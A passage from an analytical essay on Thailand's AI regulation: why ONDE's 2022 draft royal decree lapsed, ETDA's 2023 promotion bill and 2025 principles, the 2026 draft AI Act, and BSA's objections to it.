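Much of the argument over whether to use a decree or an Act depends on the law's purpose. ทฤษฎิคุณ and อำพนกิจวิวัฒน์ present the decree and the promotion bill as a choice between strict control and support for industry. Norton Rose Fulbright saw the two as compatible, with the bill removing legal barriers to testing AI and the decree reducing harm. The firm's reading fits the two texts better. The platforms decree showed that the government could also regulate such businesses without a new Act.

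But the rights critics had more to gain from an Act than they acknowledge. Through an Act, Parliament could have banned services expressly, set higher fines, and regulated the police and other state bodies as well as businesses. A decree on service businesses was poorly suited to controlling police use of face recognition, one of the clearest threats to rights raised in this debate. By June 2025, regulators were trying to merge the decree and the bill into a single instrument, according to Norton Rose Fulbright.

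A fixed list makes it easier for a business to know whether the law covers it, but a delegated list is easier to update. ChatGPT's release soon after the hearing is strong evidence that a fixed list can quickly become outdated. The association's fear of changes by the ministry is a reason to be cautious about delegation, particularly if officials could prohibit more services and so close down a lawful business. The 2021 EU proposal offered a compromise in which the Commission could add high-risk uses, but only within areas already on the list and according to stated criteria, and could not add bans. Similar limits would have addressed much of the association's concern while still letting officials respond to new uses.

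The last disagreement is over whether vague duties help business. Netipatalachoochote and Pailler concede that broad "appropriate measures" give companies flexibility, but warn that companies and officials may not know what counts as compliance. The Nation reports that Jittat Fakcharoenphol, a computer engineering academic at Kasetsart University, made a similar point at True's seminar, saying that researchers define bias in many different ways, so anyone writing AI guidelines must specify which definition they mean. A lending system can approve equal shares of men and women and still make more mistakes about one group. If the decree only prohibited unfair discrimination, the system's provider would not know whether to equalize approval rates or error rates.

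The platforms decree also provides some indirect evidence on this. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, ETDA sent businesses a 44-question survey in 2024, well after the decree took effect. Its questions included ones about the definition of a digital platform service and which services had to notify the agency. That decree had numerical thresholds, yet ETDA was still asking about its basic scope, and the AI draft's duties were less precise. A large company could have hired lawyers to negotiate with officials over what the AI draft's measures meant, but a start-up with one product would have found that much harder to afford.

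## Why the draft was not adopted and what replaced it

The draft decree lapsed without any announced decision. Neither ONDE nor the Cabinet seems to have withdrawn or rejected it, and none of the lawyers who followed it reports that it reached the Cabinet. In mid-2025 Norton Rose Fulbright still described it as under consideration, although ETDA was by then merging it into a different law. No official seems to have explained why ONDE stopped pursuing the draft, so any explanation has to be inferred from surrounding events.

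### The 2023 promotion bill

ETDA published its own bill five months after ONDE's hearing. Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on Draft Artificial Intelligence Promotion and Support Act* lists a consultation from 30 March to 13 April 2023 but omits a second round. Buranatrevedhya and Saekow report that ETDA updated the text and held another hearing in mid-2023. The software trade group BSA (2026) dates its comments on the bill to 18 August 2023, so the second round may have lasted until about then.

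The bill would have created a committee to set AI policy and standards. It also provided for data sharing between the state and business, and for testing centres where companies could try out systems under controlled conditions with a regulator's advice. Businesses could register with ETDA to receive benefits such as expert advice. The draft decree, by contrast, would have required high-risk services to register before opening.

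ทฤษฎิคุณ and อำพนกิจวิวัฒน์ describe two further provisions of the bill that the draft decree lacked. One would have created a fund to compensate people harmed by AI when nobody could identify who was responsible. The other would have required the state to protect the confidential information that providers gave it. Both writers consider the bill more flexible than either the decree or the EU's law.

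The promotion bill also included controls. It would have let regulators list AI systems that businesses could operate only under strict supervision, and extend that list to foreign operators. ETDA could have ordered a provider to correct a poor service. So for about two years, the same ministry had two drafts from different agencies that both set up a register of AI businesses and let officials single out risky systems.

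### Possible reasons

ทฤษฎิคุณ and อำพนกิจวิวัฒน์ put the turning point in July 2022, when the Cabinet approved the national AI plan. They quote the National AI Committee, which resolved at its first meeting that the state should support AI and that new laws should not obstruct its development. They present ETDA's bill as a product of this policy.

This explains why a rival bill appeared, but only partly why the decree failed. ONDE held its hearing three months after the Cabinet approved the plan, so the plan did not stop the decree at once. ETDA's promotion bill then stalled too, although the government could have taken it to parliament if it had simply preferred promotion to control. Having two overlapping drafts probably made it harder to advance either.

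Another explanation is that businesses found the drafts too broad and burdensome, but there is little evidence for this beyond the unnamed critics whom Global Law Experts mentions.

ETDA gave the closest thing to an official reason at a session on 2 May 2025. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Resumes Development of AI Regulatory Framework* (2025) reports the agency's explanation that the earlier drafts followed the EU's framework and needed to be revisited because of changes in Thai law and technology. That description fits ONDE's decree much better than ETDA's own bill. But ETDA was speaking two and a half years after the hearing, as the sponsor of the replacement. Its statement explains why ETDA rewrote the drafts, but ONDE may have had other reasons for not taking its decree further.

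No official or lawyer is on record as saying that Thailand was waiting for the final text of the EU's AI law, which was under negotiation until the end of 2023. Thailand might have been waiting, but ETDA moved further from the European model when it resumed work. No account cites a change of government as a reason the draft was not adopted.

The draft probably stalled because ONDE produced strict rules just as policy was shifting towards promoting AI, a sister agency produced a competing text, and neither had enough support to be adopted. When work resumed, ETDA led it.

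### The 2025 principles

ETDA first published draft principles for comment rather than a full bill. Sources disagree on the consultation dates. Digital Policy Alert's *Electronic Transactions Development Agency opened consultation on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) gives 9 May to 23 June 2025, while Global Law Experts gives 10 May to 9 June. The earlier closing date is more likely, because on 15 June The Phuket News' *New AI law wins government support* (2025) already described the consultation as over.

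Sak Segkhoonthod, a senior adviser at ETDA, said that the two earlier drafts would be combined as the basis for the new law. *An intelligent approach to AI governance* (Leesa-nguansuk, 2025) reports that ETDA planned to submit the principles to the Cabinet by the end of July.

The biggest change from the draft decree was that the law would no longer list prohibited or high-risk systems. Regulators in each sector would draw up the lists, and a central agency would cover whatever fell outside their remits. MLex's *Thailand opens public consultation on revised AI regulatory framework* (2025) noted the same shift when the consultation opened. ETDA reasoned that a sector's regulator knows its risks best. The principles still defined the two categories in general terms. Norton Rose Fulbright explains that prohibited-risk AI meant systems whose harm nobody could mitigate, and that using them might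 become a crime. High-risk AI could affect fundamental rights or public safety, but businesses could still use it if they met strict duties.

The principles also dealt with a weakness in the draft decree, whose "appropriate measures" gave companies little idea of what counted as compliance. According to the Tilleke & Gibbins article, reprinted by AustCham Thailand, the Australian chamber of commerce, providers of high-risk AI would have to manage risk under a framework such as ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, or the one from NIST, the US standards institute. Falling short of the standard would not automatically break the law, but the provider might have to pay for any harm that followed. Companies could therefore look up what careful conduct involved, and courts could use the same standard to judge whether a provider had been careful.

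Several other ideas were new:

- People affected by an AI decision might have a right to know about it, to receive an explanation and to contest the result. ETDA was considering whether to limit these rights to high-risk AI.
- Every act of an AI system would count as the act of a person, and developers and users could not escape responsibility merely by saying that the system was unpredictable. ETDA's 2023 bill had left open the possibility that AI might one day hold rights and duties itself.
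- Researchers could mine online text and data, with commercial use subject to the rights holders' reservations.
- Companies testing AI in good faith in a regulatory sandbox would escape penalties for resulting harm, but not civil claims for damages.

ETDA's existing AI Governance Center, rather than a new regulator, would handle enforcement. The ministry's most senior official, Wisit Wisitsora-at, backed the principles and told the press that the ministry did not want the law "to set up a barrier".

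Sector regulators worked on their own AI rules without waiting for general ones. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published a framework for AI in the capital market in 2023, according to Norton Rose Fulbright, and the Bank of Thailand and the insurance regulator held a hearing on AI guidelines in 2025. ONDE's draft would have exempted systems regulated by the SEC or the Bank of Thailand if their rules were good enough. Thailand never adopted the general minimum rules for everyone else.

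### The 2026 draft Act

The full bill came out a year after ETDA had hoped to take it to the Cabinet. Santirongyuth, Anurukwongkul and colleagues (2026) give 9 July 2026 as the release date and 14 August as the end of the consultation. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Releases New Draft Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) gives 2 July as the release date. ETDA probably released the text on 2 July and opened the formal consultation a week later, since Tun-atiruj (2026) was already analysing the text on 7 July in *Thailand draft AI bill blends EU-inspired framework with Thai regulatory approach*.

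The draft would regulate risky AI. Like the 2023 bill, it would also promote AI by setting up a sandbox, data-sharing infrastructure and a system of standards and certification. The table compares the draft's controls with those in ONDE's draft.

| | 2022 draft decree | 2026 draft Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Royal decree under the Electronic Transactions Act | Act of parliament, with much of the detail in later decrees |
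| Prohibited uses | Subliminal manipulation; social scoring; exploiting vulnerable groups; live biometric identification in public | Subliminal manipulation; unfair discrimination on a broad scale from irrelevant data; other serious risks that a committee announces |
| High-risk systems | Listed in an annex to the decree | Designated by royal decree, in certain fields, where the supervising agency considers it necessary |
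| Registration or licensing | Registration of every high-risk service | Notification, registration or a licence, if a separate decree requires it |
| Foreign providers | Local representative and registration | Local coordinator or representative |
| Liability | Compensation or another remedy, as the parent Act required | Joint liability, whether or not there was intent or negligence |
| Fines | Up to 1 million baht per order for a registered business | 1 million to 5 million baht |

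#### Prohibited uses

Buranatrevedhya and Saekow say that one of the 2022 prohibitions covered AI that exploits vulnerabilities, such as those of children or people with disabilities. This supports the view that ONDE copied the EU's ban and that the reference to accessing "sensitive personal information" was a mistake. They also say that the bans had limited exceptions.

The prohibitions named in 2026 don't include that ban or the one on live biometric identification. The loss of the second is worse for the draft's rights-minded critics, because an Act could have applied it to the police as well. The ban on social scoring may survive in another form. The EU's 2021 proposal targeted scores that harmed people in settings unrelated to where the data came from, and the Thai ban on broad discrimination from irrelevant data sounds like a loose version of that.

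#### High-risk systems and registration

Section 35 of the draft brings back the royal decree in a narrower role. The 2022 decree would have contained all the definitions, bans, duties and registration requirements. Now the Act would contain the duties, and a decree would specify which systems they apply to. Another decree could require notification, registration or a licence, the same three options as in the Electronic Transactions Act.

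This gives the controls a stronger legal basis, because parliament would have approved the bans and penalties itself. It also means that no AI system in Thailand would be classified as high-risk on the day the Act is published.

The fields open to designation are national security, health, the environment, energy, communications, transport and public utilities. They exclude employment, education and consumer credit, which are central to the European list. Under the 2026 design, a supervising agency must also ask for a designation, so software that screens job applicants could easily go undesignated because it has no obvious regulator.

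Systems that a decree designates are subject to more extensive duties than in ONDE's 2022 draft. Tilleke & Gibbins report that the regulator may issue guidelines on 13 subjects, including bias and complaint handling. Deployers would have to assign capable people to oversee the system, which the 2022 draft did not require. They would also have to keep logs for at least six months and notify the authorities of unforeseen risks, a clearer test than the 2022 draft's "national risks". Rajah & Tann Asia finds little guidance on which preventive measures would be adequate, a complaint also made about the 2022 draft.

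#### Foreign providers and liability

The two main accounts differ on which foreign providers must appoint a coordinator. BSA reads section 40 as requiring only foreign providers of high-risk AI to appoint one in Thailand. Tilleke & Gibbins write that foreign providers serving Thai deployers or users must appoint a coordinator or representative, and that for some types of system this person needs authority to act without any limit on liability. The draft may well have one rule for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. Either way, the unlimited liability is new, and the regulator could ask a court to order internet providers to block a system whose provider did not comply.

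The 2026 draft is tougher on liability. A person who suffers loss from a breach of the Act would not have to prove that anyone was careless. The defences are force majeure (events beyond anyone's control), the victim's own conduct, and compliance with an official order.

Under ONDE's draft, the hypothetical Singapore company whose face recognition service leads guards in a Bangkok shopping centre to stop innocent shoppers would have had to register and keep the seven measures in place. Under the 2026 draft, it would have no high-risk duties unless a decree designated the service, and shop security does not obviously belong to any of the listed fields. No named ban would cover connecting the service to live cameras. If the company broke the Act, it and the shopping centre might both be liable for the shoppers' losses without proof of fault, but few duties would be in force for it to break.

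### BSA's objections

BSA, whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services, filed its comments on the last day of the consultation. It supported a risk-based law but objected to much of the draft.

BSA objects that section 33 would let the committee prohibit further categories of AI by announcement, without any criteria in the Act to guide it. BSA would prefer no prohibited tier at all but, failing that, wants a closed list of specific practices with periodic review. The closed list is the stronger proposal, since a business can hardly plan around a ban that officials may announce later. Thai AI entrepreneurs had a similar worry in 2022 about changes by the ministry. BSA's case is also helped by an oddity in the draft, which requires a royal decree to designate a system as high-risk but only an announcement to ban one, even though a ban is the heavier measure.

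BSA fears that each regulator would start designating high-risk AI in its own sector with no common threshold. The same software could then be high-risk in a hospital and unregulated in a power station. BSA also points out that designating types of system instead of uses could cover harmless or protective tools, such as security software. It asks for a single central list of uses.

This objection is fair, though a little overstated. Regulators would start the process, but the government as a whole issues a royal decree, so it would have at least one chance to spot an inconsistency. Different treatment is also sometimes right, because errors in a hospital and a warehouse do different amounts of harm. BSA's own examples of high-risk AI are systems that make consequential decisions about hiring, promotion, dismissal, credit, healthcare or housing. Most of these are missing from section 35, and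 they are close to what ONDE's drafters meant by effects on rights and liberties. On this point BSA, a trade group for large software companies, is asking for something closer to the 2022 draft than ETDA is.

BSA also objects that the liability rule has no cap and makes each party liable for damage it did not cause. It argues that existing civil law already provides compensation for fault. That is true, but an ordinary claimant would struggle to prove fault inside an AI system. BSA's alternative would make developers liable for design and deployers liable for use. This would divide liability more fairly between companies but be harder on victims, who would first have to work out which company was to blame.

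Other objections concern powers unlike any described in accounts of ONDE's draft. The committee could set contract terms for AI suppliers to state bodies and critical infrastructure, and require some of their AI processing to take place in Thailand. BSA argues that a Thailand-only rule would weaken security software in particular, because it works by comparing threats across many countries.

Finally, BSA objects to the timetable. The main duties would start 180 days after publication, possibly before the decrees and standards that explain them are issued. BSA wants the duties to start 12 to 18 months after those measures are issued. A decree could set its own starting date, as ETDA's platforms decree did, but nothing BSA cites in the draft would guarantee that.

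ETDA does not seem to have replied in public to any of this.

### Since the consultation closed

ETDA still has to review the comments on the draft, consult other agencies and revise the text. The ministry then submits it to the Cabinet for approval in principle, after which it goes to parliament. Rajah & Tann Asia reports that the law is generally expected to take between six and 24 months.

The AI Act had almost certainly not reached the Cabinet stage by late October 2026. Bangkokbiznews' *ครม.รับทราบสถานะ ‘ร่างกฎหมาย‘ 39 ฉบับ ดันผ่านสภาแก้ปัญหาเศรษฐกิจ* (2026) reports that on 20 October the Cabinet noted the status of 39 bills it had already approved. The article names every bill then under review by the Council of State, the first stage after approval, and the AI Act is not among them. It names only some of the bills already in parliament, but an AI bill whose consultation ended in August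 could hardly have got that far.

ETDA has meanwhile gone ahead with work that needs no new law. SpringNews' *ETDA เปิดวิสัยทัศน์ปี 2570* (2026) reports that the agency's plans for 2027 include impact assessments, risk testing, training and turning its governance centre into a "practice center". The agency has not dropped the bill. In August, *สร้างระบบนิเวศ AI ที่เคารพสิทธิมนุษยชน* (2026), from The Active at the public broadcaster Thai PBS, reported preparations to advance the bill as a way to assess risks and settle who is responsible. On 18 November, PostToday's *เปิดแนวทางธรรมาภิบาล AI ในอุตสาหกรรมต่างๆ จากต่างประเทศมาถึงไทย* (2026) listed the bill among ETDA's current plans, along with a governance sandbox.

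People still disagree about whether Thailand needs such a law. According to PostToday's *พชร เสนอ 4 ทางกำกับ AI* (2026), Phachara Naripthaphan proposed in September that the country set a framework but not rush into strict legislation, use existing laws for immediate problems, and tie investment incentives to skills and value created in Thailand.

Bangkokbiznews reports that a bill for a new Electronic Transactions Act is already before the House of Representatives. The title lacks the serial number that Thai amending Acts carry, so the bill would probably replace the whole 2001 Act, including the section ONDE based its draft decree on.
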